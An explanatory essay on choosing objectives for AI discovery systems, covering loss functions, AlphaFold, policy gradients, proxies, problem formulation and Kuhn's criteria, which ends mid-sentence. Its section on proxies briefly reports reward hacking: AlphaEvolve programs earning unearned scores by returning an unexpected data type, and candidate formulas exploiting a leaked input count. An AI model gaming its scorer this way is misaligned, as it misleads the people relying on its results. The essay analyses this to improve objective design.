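# Specifying objectives for open-ended scientific discovery

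## What a loss function does, and what changes when the aim is a discovery

An objective is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximize or minimize. Most machine learning uses loss functions, objectives that measure how far a model's output falls from a target that somebody already knows. In recent years researchers have also built systems to propose hypotheses, choose experiments, or search for algorithms and proofs that nobody has found yet. Some of these systems, often called AI scientists, use language models to carry out several stages of research with little human direction. Discovery systems have no known target, so their builders must decide what to reward. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) ask, "What should these systems actually optimize?"

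### How a loss works

Suppose a model $f_\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training data are $n$ pairs, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$. A function $\ell$ gives the error on a single pair, and the loss is the average of these errors:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

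Training lowers $L$ in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, so the training program moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Gradient descent can be worked by hand with two data points. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the model $f(x)=wx$, and squared error. The loss is then $L(w)=\tfrac12\big[(w-2)^2+(2w-3)^2\big]$. At $w=1$, the predictions are 1 and 2, each one too low, and the loss is 1. The derivative, $(w-2)+2(2w-3)$, is −3, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. One step with learning rate $\eta=0.1$ takes $w$ to 1.3 and the loss to 0.325. Further steps bring $w$ towards 1.6, where the derivative is zero and the loss has its minimum of 0.1. The loss cannot reach zero because no line through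 the origin passes through both points. A large network has billions of parameters, but each step is computed in the same way and still uses the right answers, which in this example are 2 and 3.

### AlphaFold, where the recipe works

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, is the standard example of a scientific problem that suits this recipe. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, list what a scientist has to specify for such a problem: an input, an output, and a way to compare the output with the truth. They call this the "easy problem" of science, easy in form but often very laborious in practice. AlphaFold's inputs were amino-acid sequences. The correct structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where biologists deposit structures they have determined by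 experiment. By the time Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, each taking months to years of work. Because that work was already done, checking a prediction during training required no new experiments.

To compare the predicted structure with the true one, the team used a loss called frame-aligned point error. Each amino acid has a position and orientation in space, called its frame. The training program lays the predicted structure over the true one so that one frame matches, measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position, and repeats this for the other frames. The loss combines these distances, with a cap on how much each can count. The program can compute how moving an atom slightly would change the distances, so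 it has a gradient to follow.

AlphaFold was tested in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers use protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. The training loss used a different measure of distance, but success on it carried over to the contest measure because both compared a prediction with the protein's known structure.

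In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved the group, which had largely completed its task as measured by the benchmark it had chosen. John Moult, a co-founder of the CASP contest, told Randolph that DeepMind had picked a problem where "they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". The benefits outside the contest have been large, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. But defining the problem so cleanly also determined what the system would leave out. Jumper and colleagues explain that training pushes AlphaFold towards the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Many proteins switch among several shapes as they work, and Randolph notes that researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

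### What discovery lacks

This kind of training relies on six conditions. AlphaFold met all six, but discovery work meets few of them, and which ones it meets depends on the work.

| Condition | AlphaFold | Generating hypotheses | Choosing experiments | Searching with a scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets known in advance | Yes | No | No | No |
| An error for each example | Yes | No | No, only a measurement | No, a score instead |
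| Cheap evaluation | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Interest in the average case | Yes | No | Seldom | No, in the best candidate |
| A goal that stays fixed | Yes | No | Often not | Only if the first scoring program was right |
| A usable gradient | Yes | No | No | Seldom |

A loss function is hardest to specify for hypotheses, because anyone who could supply the correct hypothesis as a target would already have made the discovery. A builder could train a model on the hypotheses in past papers, but the loss would then measure how closely its output resembles what scientists have already thought. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing a new idea may take months, that the criteria for success shift as a project goes on, and that projects usually have several goals (accuracy, explanatory power, cost, novelty) with no stable order among them.

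Experiments at least return a number. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, write the situation as follows. Let $x$ be a design, say the ingredients and furnace temperature for a catalyst, and let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the unknown mechanism by which nature turns designs into outcomes. With $r$ as a score for the outcome, the experimenter wants the $x$ that maximises

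$$f(x)=r\big(x,\mathcal{M}^*(x)\big)$$

but sees only $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, the true value plus noise. Nobody has a formula for $\mathcal{M}^*$, so nobody can differentiate it. In materials research each reading can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Methods for such problems have to manage on very little data. AntBO, an antibody-design program that Yu and colleagues describe, found strongly binding candidates after fewer than fifty evaluations, whereas AlphaFold's main training run went through about 10 million samples.

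*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) contrasts campaigns to improve a property, such as a battery material's conductivity, with campaigns to find out which of several explanations is true. A chemist testing explanations may deliberately choose conditions likely to give a mediocre result, because the rival explanations predict different results there. Which of two proposed experiments is better therefore depends on the aim, and the question has no answer until someone has settled which aim applies.

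Search with a scoring program is the most favourable case. In AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly rewrite a piece of code, and a program supplied by the user scores every version. Nobody needs to know the best answer beforehand. Only the best candidate matters, so a run that produces ten thousand failures and one record-breaking construction has succeeded. The goal can change here too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, compares using it to laboratory science, where many details of an experiment become clear only once it is under way. In open-ended search, where the system chooses its own questions, there is no scoring program to begin with.

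### Doing without a gradient

Of these gaps, the missing gradient looks the most forbidding to anyone who has just learned how training works. It is the one that researchers know best how to fill. Suppose a model generates candidates $x$ with probabilities $p_\theta(x)$, and each candidate earns a reward $R(x)$, a number that the system tries to increase. The reward may be a laboratory reading or a bare pass or fail. The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$. The policy-gradient identity gives its slope:

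$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The expected reward is the sum $\sum_x p_\theta(x)R(x)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_x R(x)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an expectation, which a program can estimate by drawing candidates and averaging. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, but the reward can be a black box because the derivation never requires differentiating $R$.

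*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from experimental design in which the score is one if a new design beats the best so far and zero otherwise. The slope of that score is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent on it would make no progress, but the expected score has a usable gradient. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the technique for estimating such a gradient to papers from 1968 and 1969. The technique is now in daily use for training language models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same expected reward and derives the main policy-gradient algorithms for training these models by reinforcement, from REINFORCE to the more recent GRPO.

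Gradient estimates based on this identity are noisy, and the noise is highest where discovery is hardest. For example, a model might propose a correct proof with probability $p$, earning a reward of 1, and a wrong one otherwise, earning 0. If its single parameter is the log-odds of success, the identity gives an expected gradient of $p(1-p)$. At even odds that is 0.25. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the gradient is about 0.001, and on average 999 of every thousand samples earn no reward and contribute nothing to the estimate. Mohamed and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise without changing the average, but no constant can add information that the rewards lack. Following the gradient also raises the expected reward, which is not the same as raising the reward of the best candidate.

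Evolutionary search needs even less mathematics. The program scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a version called evolution strategies, in which the candidates are slightly perturbed copies of a model and each round shifts the parameters towards the perturbations that scored higher. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, although many researchers had believed it could not work on modern networks. It outperformed established reinforcement-learning methods in several ways, including its tolerance of delayed rewards. AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary search to computer programs, so *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the user's scoring program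 the "fitness function".

### Saying what to reward

Engineers can therefore raise almost any number a machine can report, given enough tries, but choosing which number to raise is harder. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe that optimisation methods for drug and materials design assume the right objectives are known at the outset, which is seldom true. They consider the optimisation itself already efficient, and see the bottleneck as the manual trial and error by which scientists decide what to optimise.

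Zhang and colleagues ran one search system on one task, designing solvers for 3-SAT (a standard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions), and changed only the objective. The starting solver could handle puzzles of up to 453 variables. One objective was the share of puzzles solved at 320 variables, a size the starting solver already managed. After 56 new designs, the limit was still 453. When the objective was an expert's formula that predicted how much computation it would take to solve puzzles with 2,000 variables, the limit rose to 1,280 in one run and 640 in another. The researchers had picked their weak objectives to expose failures, and the gap between the two expert runs shows how much luck was involved. Still, a stronger optimiser would have helped little with the 320-variable objective, because the score had almost no room to rise.

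Both scores were proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want, which here was to solve large puzzles quickly.

The most trustworthy scores come from a verifier, a program that checks or scores a candidate answer, such as a proof checker or a timing test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement, recommends using a verifier wherever one is available, because verifiers give the same score every time, cost almost nothing to run, and can't be flattered. They work only on tasks that have a checkable answer, and with many of them a pass doesn't prove that the answer is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the example of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. These test necessary conditions for correctness, so a program that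 fails is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover.

Goodhart's law states that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Among ordinary candidates, a decent proxy tracks real quality. A long search for high proxy scores turns up unusual candidates that score well without being good. If the proxy is noisy, the top score is also partly due to luck. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes AlphaEvolve programs that returned an unexpected type of data, which caused the scoring program to give them high scores they had not earned.

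*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a subtler case. The mathematicians were looking for a formula to track the progress of a procedure that repairs singular points, the places where a geometric shape is not smooth. The formula was supposed to depend on the singularity itself, but in the first few runs some candidates used a count of the objects the procedure had created so far. The count had been accidentally included in the input data, and it indicated how far the procedure had run. The scoring program did not rule this out. The paper concludes that what a discovered formula means depends on the test cases, input features, penalties and stopping rule, all of which somebody had to choose.

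## Choosing the problem before there is anything to optimise

AlphaFold's training, the catalyst searches and the 3-SAT runs all started from a problem that people had already set up. Battleday and Gershman argue that setting up the problem is the harder part of science, and that no algorithm could do it as of 2024. They call this the "hard problem" and contrast it with the "easy problem" that AlphaFold solved. They attribute Einstein's advantage over his colleagues to the problem he posed rather than to a brain that was better at fitting functions.

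Formulating a problem, in their scheme, means deciding which phenomena a theory has to explain and which constraints it must satisfy, given what scientists already know. After that, what remains is ordinary optimisation. If $D$ stands for the chosen phenomena, $H$ for the theories that the constraints allow, and $L$ for a score of how badly a theory does, the remaining task is to find

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H} L(h,D)$$

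An optimiser picks $h$ only after people have picked $D$, $H$ and $L$. Working scientists go back and change these choices when a theory turns out to contradict itself or to explain more than anyone intended, or when an experiment turns up something nobody had counted as part of the subject. Battleday and Gershman say that in most AI systems for science, the builders make these choices once, beforehand. They say the difficulty of choosing a problem arises for a first-year graduate student looking for something to work on as well as in revolutions in physics.

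Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made a related objection in 1992 to programs that rediscovered famous laws. They argued that the programmers knew the answer and so supplied only the relevant facts, already arranged in the form the answer required. Battleday and Gershman test this objection on particular programs by comparing each one with the history it imitates.

### Oxygen

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal gives off a substance called phlogiston when it burns or rusts. This belief made it hard to explain why lead gains weight when slowly heated. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and collected a gas. Antoine Lavoisier eventually named the gas oxygen and concluded that it enters a metal during heating.

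Rose and Langley (1986), in *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, describe STAHLp, a program meant to reproduce this kind of reasoning. Its input for the mercury case is two reactions:

- mercury → calx + phlogiston (the old theory)
- calx → mercury + oxygen (Priestley's observation)

STAHLp treats reactions rather like equations. It infers from the old theory that mercury consists of calx and phlogiston. It substitutes this into Priestley's reaction, which becomes calx → calx + phlogiston + oxygen, and then cancels the calx on both sides. That leaves phlogiston and oxygen coming from nothing. A reaction with one side empty is the only kind of error the program checks for.

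The program removes the error by editing its own inputs. It lists the possible repairs, counts how many important beliefs each would disturb, and adopts the one that would disturb the fewest.

| Repair | What it implies | Beliefs disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Add phlogiston and oxygen to Priestley's starting materials | Both were there and nobody noticed | 1 |
| Add phlogiston to Priestley's starting materials and delete his oxygen | Priestley imagined the gas | 1 |
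| Add oxygen to the mercury in the old reaction and delete the phlogiston | Mercury takes up oxygen, as Lavoisier held | 2 |
| Delete the phlogiston from the old reaction and the oxygen from Priestley's | Neither substance took part | 2 |

In Rose and Langley's figures, the oxygen repair has a penalty of 2 and two other repairs have a penalty of 1. STAHLp picks at random between those two, and its output keeps the phlogiston theory of mercury. This contradicts Battleday and Gershman, who write that STAHLp chooses the oxygen repair. Rose and Langley add that the oxygen repair's penalty would have been even higher if the program had held more phlogiston-based beliefs. They offer STAHLp as a model of normal science, in which chemists set an anomaly aside to save a theory that has worked, and say that it does not account for "revolutionary science".

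This correction strengthens Battleday and Gershman's case. STAHLp could generate Lavoisier's hypothesis, but because its objective was to disturb as few beliefs as possible, it ranked that hypothesis below one that removed Priestley's gas from the record. Rose and Langley proposed a different objective for a later version, which would count how often each rejected repair came up again and adopt it once the evidence for it exceeded the evidence for the reaction it would replace.

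The choice of inputs mattered as much. When Rose and Langley gave STAHLp eight reactions written in the language of phlogiston, it inferred that iron is made of phlogiston and calx of iron. When they gave it six premises taken from Lavoisier, one of them closer to a theoretical statement than to an observation, it inferred Lavoisier's compositions. The program worked correctly both times, and each time it produced the theory whose terms were used in the input.

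Lavoisier had no input like the one given to STAHLp. According to Battleday and Gershman, most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air had chemical properties, so "oxygen" was not something a reaction could contain. Lavoisier brought air into chemistry, began tracking its volume and weight, and had new equipment built to measure the densities of different airs. He used the conservation of mass in his work at a time when many people thought substances could dissipate into nothing. STAHLp's notation lists which substances go into a reaction and which come out, but not their amounts, so it cannot express the fact that lead gains weight. STAHLp was also given two clear facts, while Lavoisier had many inconsistent reports, including inconclusive or negative evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight.

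### Gravitation and the electromagnetic field

The other program Battleday and Gershman discuss, *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. Udrescu and Tegmark made tables from 100 equations in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, each with 100,000 rows of randomly generated inputs. Their program recovered all 100 equations, while the best earlier software recovered 71.

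For Newton's law of gravitation, the table gives the force $F$ and nine other columns: the constant $G$, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The program first uses the physical units of the columns to combine them into six ratios without units. It then trains a neural network to imitate the data, and probes the network for regularities. The network's output depends on the two bodies' $y$-coordinates only through their difference, and the same holds for $z$, which removes two more variables. What is left splits into a part that depends on the masses and a part that depends on the positions. In the new variables the law is

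$$\frac{F}{Gm_1^2/x_1^2}=\frac{a}{(b-1)^2+g^2+h^2}$$

with $a=m_2/m_1$, $b=x_2/x_1$, and $g$ and $h$ the separations in the other two directions divided by $x_1$. The numerator is a polynomial, and so is the denominator once the program turns that part upside down, so simple polynomial fitting finishes the job.

A step counts as solved when the typical error falls below a threshold:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2}<\varepsilon$$

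The threshold is $10^{-4}$ for polynomial fits. When the program has to try formulas by brute force, it also selects for a short combined description of the formula and its errors. Udrescu and Tegmark grade the final answer by subtracting the true law and using algebra software to check that the difference simplifies to zero, which is possible only when the law is already known.

Battleday and Gershman point out that the column headings already contain much of the physics. Newton had to propose that only masses and positions mattered, that a constant of proportionality existed, and that bodies act on each other at a distance instead of through a medium. The table treats $G$ as another variable whose value differs from row to row, and no astronomer could have observed those values. The error threshold gives some feedback on the choice of columns, because no formula would fit without one of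 the masses. But a bad fit would not show which quantity was missing, especially if nobody had thought of measuring it.

The choice of coordinates is similar. Udrescu and Tegmark cite Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, after about 40 failed attempts with other ovals, as a historical case of symbolic regression. The orbit is an ellipse around the Sun, but seen from the Earth, the planet's path across the sky has loops. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) concludes that automated methods still rely on experts to prepare the data, and above all to choose the coordinate system.

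No program has reproduced James Clerk Maxwell's route to the electromagnetic field. Battleday and Gershman, following the historian Nancy Nersessian, describe how Maxwell started with a deliberately narrow problem, explaining Michael Faraday's observations of magnets and induced currents. He modelled magnetism as vortices spinning in a medium. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small "idle-wheel" particles between them, as engineers put idle wheels between gears. The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current, so he let them move and brought currents into the theory. He then added electrostatic effects and the polarisation of light.

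Maxwell changed $D$ and $H$ at almost every step. He added the idle wheels because of friction inside the model, which no measure of fit to Faraday's data would have shown. AI Feynman could not have produced Maxwell's field equations, because they are written in derivatives and the program's formulas contain none. Udrescu and Tegmark also left equations with derivatives or integrals out of their test. The program's first step is to simplify the problem using units, a method that Battleday and Gershman credit Maxwell with inventing.

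### Simon's view that discovery is search

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, defends nearly the opposite position in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987). He held that discovery needs no theory of its own because it consists of ordinary problem solving. Scientists do heuristic search, using rules of thumb to explore a large set of possibilities, as chess players do when choosing a move or doctors when making a diagnosis. Battleday and Gershman object that this describes how to solve a problem somebody has already stated. But Simon's list of things to search through includes problems and representations as well as theories and experiments.

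Simon's main evidence was a set of programs that reproduced historical discoveries when started from "essentially the same initial conditions" as the discoverer. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon later added that four of fourteen college students had rediscovered Kepler's third law from unlabelled data. The students had been given the right numbers and asked to find a function that fit them. Most of the disagreement is about whether starting conditions like these match the discoverer's, and the history of oxygen suggests that they often don't.

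Simon's account of how he found his life's problem is better evidence, because nobody assigned him the problem. In 1935, as a student, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. He had learned in economics that the officials should equalise the return on the last dollar spent on each. Simon saw no sign of anyone trying, and couldn't see how they could, since nobody had a way to compare the value of better maintenance with that of better activities. He began to ask how people decide when no one can define what they are supposed to be maximising, and he worked on that question for the next fifty-two years.

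On this account, a problem arises when an observation contradicts an expectation, and a program can detect a contradiction. KEKADA, which Simon built with Deepak Kulkarni to simulate Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea, looked for explanations when predictions failed. Simon admitted that he had not worked out what KEKADA would need to find the Milwaukee problem.

Simon was equally frank about a second discovery, which concerned word frequencies. About half the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times, so the share occurring $i$ times is $1/(i(i+1))$. Simon had known data of this kind since perhaps 1936. He explained it in 1954, helped by an image of water cascading through a series of pools, each filling as fast as it drains, just as words move from the group used once to the group used twice and so on. He could reconstruct most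 of the steps as search, but he could not explain where the image came from, and the same difficulty arises with Maxwell's idle wheels.

### Searching over formulations

Could a program search for problems, then? Write $\varphi$ for a formulation, meaning a choice of phenomena, allowed theories and score. The search now has two levels:

$$\max_{\varphi}\,V(\varphi,\hat h_\varphi),\qquad \hat h_\varphi=\arg\min_{h\in H_\varphi}L_\varphi(h,D_\varphi)$$

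The inner level is the easy problem. The outer level needs a source of candidate formulations and a measure $V$ of how good each one is.

Programs seem able to supply candidate problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists places where a program could look for questions, including contradictions between publications, unexplained clusters in data, and measurements that existing theories predict poorly. A program could also start from a human goal, such as curing a disease, and work backwards to the uncertainties in the way. *OptScientist* (2026) automates part of what AI Feynman's users did by hand. One of its agents proposes candidate variables and mechanisms, and a model turns observational data into a compact law. Its builders applied it to two real data sets whose laws nobody knew, but they had still decided in advance what form a law would take, because the system looks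 only for laws that are solutions of optimisation problems.

Defining $V$ is much harder. Goodness of fit is unsuitable because a program could improve it by dropping every awkward phenomenon from $D$. Maxwell also narrowed his problem at the start, but he did so in order to widen it later, and a score computed at that moment would not have shown the difference. Errors measured under different formulations are not comparable either. For example, a chemist who weighs the air and one who ignores it are fitting different data. Zhang and colleagues observe that an objective for choosing objectives also has to come from somewhere, and that a system can game it just as easily. Their own system revises its objectives as it searches, but a person still sets the overall goal.

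Part of $V$ depends on people. Simon's test of a good problem was that someone would care about the answer and that the scientist has some idea how to begin. A program might judge from its own abilities how promising a first step is, but whether anyone would care depends on what people want. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also calls the importance of a question partly social.

The outer search may still be possible. Milwaukee's officials divided the budget without a common measure of value. Simon's later answer was that people who cannot optimise look for something good enough. Human scientists have no written $V$ either; they absorb a sense of what matters from advisers, seminars and colleagues. Battleday and Gershman propose teaching AI systems in a similar way, so their hard problem is better read as a demand for judgment than as a proof that search must fail. Reports of how well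 current systems choose problems are mostly informal so far, although researchers have begun to test this. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) says that experienced researchers often find AI weak at finding problems, and leaves open whether that will last. It also warns that scientists who hand over the daily work of solving problems may lose the expertise they need to find them.

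### The pull of what is easy to measure

Simon also noticed in Milwaukee that each department wanted more money for the part of the work it was responsible for, because that was a goal it could act on. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe a similar tendency in research that uses AI. They call it the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics in running the Vietnam War. People measure what is easy to measure, disregard what they cannot count, presume it unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. Machine learning needs numerical rewards and usually a lot of data, so it draws scientists towards questions that offer both.

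As evidence, Bisht and colleagues cite Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), who studied 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times the citations, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. The fall is in the direction the argument predicts, though it is small and may partly reflect which fields took up AI first.

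A measurable question can also be the right one. Biologists wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step, into a working protein. Battleday and Gershman think part of AlphaFold's genius was that its builders asked only what the final shape would be, a question for which they had abundant data. Biology still lacks a model of the folding process, but the builders knew they were leaving it out, so they avoided the McNamara fallacy, which begins when people forget what they have left out.

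Bisht and colleagues' running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions between the electrodes of a solid-state battery. Programs such as MatterGen can generate candidate materials for whatever property the user specifies, such as high ionic conductivity. But a good conductor may react with the electrodes (poor interfacial stability) or be impossible to make in bulk, and no single easily computed quantity covers all these requirements. Before anyone runs the tool, someone who knows the field has to judge which requirement is currently holding batteries back and which candidates a laboratory could actually test. Conductivity is attractive partly because it is easy to quantify. Asking several language models to choose may not help much, since Bisht and colleagues also found that different companies' models propose similar hypotheses.

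### When the reward should change

A good choice at the start may not stay good. Bisht and colleagues argue that the right reward in an investigation is non-stationary, meaning that it depends on what the investigators have learned so far. Suppose a simulation predicts that an electrolyte will conduct well, but a laboratory sample conducts badly. A system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard the material. A researcher would ask whether the simulation had left something out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains. If it had, the failed sample is worth more than another success, because researchers can use it to correct later predictions.

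Bisht and colleagues give the historical example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. He had found quasicrystals, and received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. Many of Shechtman's colleagues rejected it too, so this failing is not unique to machines. STAHLp is a clearer example of the effect of a fixed objective, because one of the two repairs that scored best under its objective was to delete the oxygen.

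But most anomalies are mistakes, and a system free to change its reward after every bad result could excuse any failure. It would need a rule for when the evidence justifies a change. Rose and Langley made an early attempt at one when they proposed counting recurring repairs. Bisht and colleagues want AI systems to keep an explicit record of their hypotheses and their confidence in each, and to revise it as results come in. They also suggest training models on public reviews of papers and research proposals, which show experts judging what is worth doing.

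They restrict their argument to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics, where they think a system gets faster and more complete feedback on its errors. A proof checker either accepts the result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials research, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the measurements before they count as evidence. The exemption is convincing for checking answers but weaker for choosing questions, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is important or trivial.

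## Weighing the qualities that make a result good science

People who agree on a problem still need the score $L$, which measures how badly each candidate theory does. A theory's errors make up part of that score. Scientists also want theories to be simple, to fit the rest of science and to lead to new research. A complete objective would have to include all these qualities and give each one a weight.

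### Kuhn's five criteria

The usual starting point is a list by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related parts of nature.
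- **Scope:** its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to relationships they had not noticed.

Kuhn did not think the list was complete. He argued that scientists who share it can still rank theories differently without being irrational, partly because each criterion is imprecise. For example, Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the broad features of planetary motion. But predicting where a planet would be on a given date, which was an astronomer's job, took about as much work in either system.

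The criteria also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy's system over Copernicus's, because a moving Earth contradicted the physics of the time, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Neither system was more accurate until Kepler revised Copernicus's theory, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn suggests that if astronomers had judged by accuracy alone, nobody would have worked on the theory long enough to make it accurate.

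Even when accuracy is the only criterion, each of two theories can be better at explaining different facts. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to explain. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which facts mattered more. Rose and Langley made that decision for STAHLp when they left weights out of its notation.

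Kuhn called these criteria values. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that the word suggests scientists choose the criteria freely. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but people can legitimately hold opposite values. If the criteria rest on facts, some ways of weighing them in an objective may be mistaken.

### Understanding as an aim beyond prediction

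*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of norms for AI systems. It defines scientific alignment as designing these systems, and the institutions that govern them, to serve the aims of science.

| Norm | What it asks of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Traceability | A chain of inference connects each conclusion to evidence and earlier knowledge |
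| Coherence | Results agree with each other and with established findings, or the system flags the conflict |
| Verifiability | Scientists can check the results against nature and earlier work |
| Calibration | The stated uncertainty is accurate, even when several models feed into one another |
| Intelligibility | Scientists can find out what drives a result, how it would change with the inputs, and where it stops applying |

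Kuhn's criteria apply to a theory, whereas several of these norms apply to how a system reached and reported it, so two systems could propose the same theory and deserve different scores. Thais and colleagues intend the norms for every science but expect each field to define them in its own way. For example, chemists verify a result by repeating the experiment, but astronomers cannot rerun the events they study, so they look for independent lines of evidence that agree.

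Thais and colleagues argue that without explicit norms, builders optimise whatever proxy is available. One of their examples is GNoME, a program that searches for stable crystals. Critics consider the crystals it predicts mostly impossible to make and of little use. Even a perfect predictor would not satisfy Thais and colleagues, because they see understanding as the shared aim of all the sciences. On their account, people who understand a phenomenon can explain why it happens, say what would have happened under other conditions, and apply what they know to related cases. AlphaFold falls short of this aim because it leaves out the process by which proteins fold.

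An ordinary loss function cannot measure this kind of understanding. Two models that give the same output for every input in the data have the same loss, even if one is a short law that a student could learn and the other is a network with a billion parameters.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Thais and colleagues go further and say that such an oracle would not be doing science. But an oracle that was right about every possible experiment could answer any what-if question, one at a time. Its users would lack a general pattern that let them work out the answers for themselves and decide what to ask next. This is a serious loss in fundamental science, to which Thais and colleagues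 limit their argument, but a doctor who needs a drug that works might reasonably settle for correct predictions.

Thais and colleagues set aside the possibility that AI's own understanding might replace ours, since they see no evidence that this is imminent. They add that if we stopped training human scientists, nobody could tell when the machines were wrong. Krenn and Champion want definitions of understanding, curiosity, creativity and other scientific aims that apply to both humans and machines and that a program can compute. For understanding, they start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". This definition does not depend on human psychology, but it is hard to apply to a program, which works by calculating.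 Krenn and Champion therefore propose testing whether a system can teach what it has found. They concede that this test does not scale, so it would be a poor reward for a long automated search.

Krenn's work in physics includes machine designs that researchers understood and others that they could not explain. A program called Theseus represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and reduces each solution to its essentials. The researchers saw at once why one solution worked and extended the idea to more complex forms of entanglement. Another program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than the best human designs. The team could check the calculations, but after half a year they still could not explain why the designs worked, which would not matter if sensitivity were the only objective.

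### Adding up the scores

The obvious way to combine several criteria is to score each one and add the scores with weights. Suppose theory X scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and theory Y scores 7 and 8. If accuracy has weight $w$ and simplicity has weight $1-w$, the totals are

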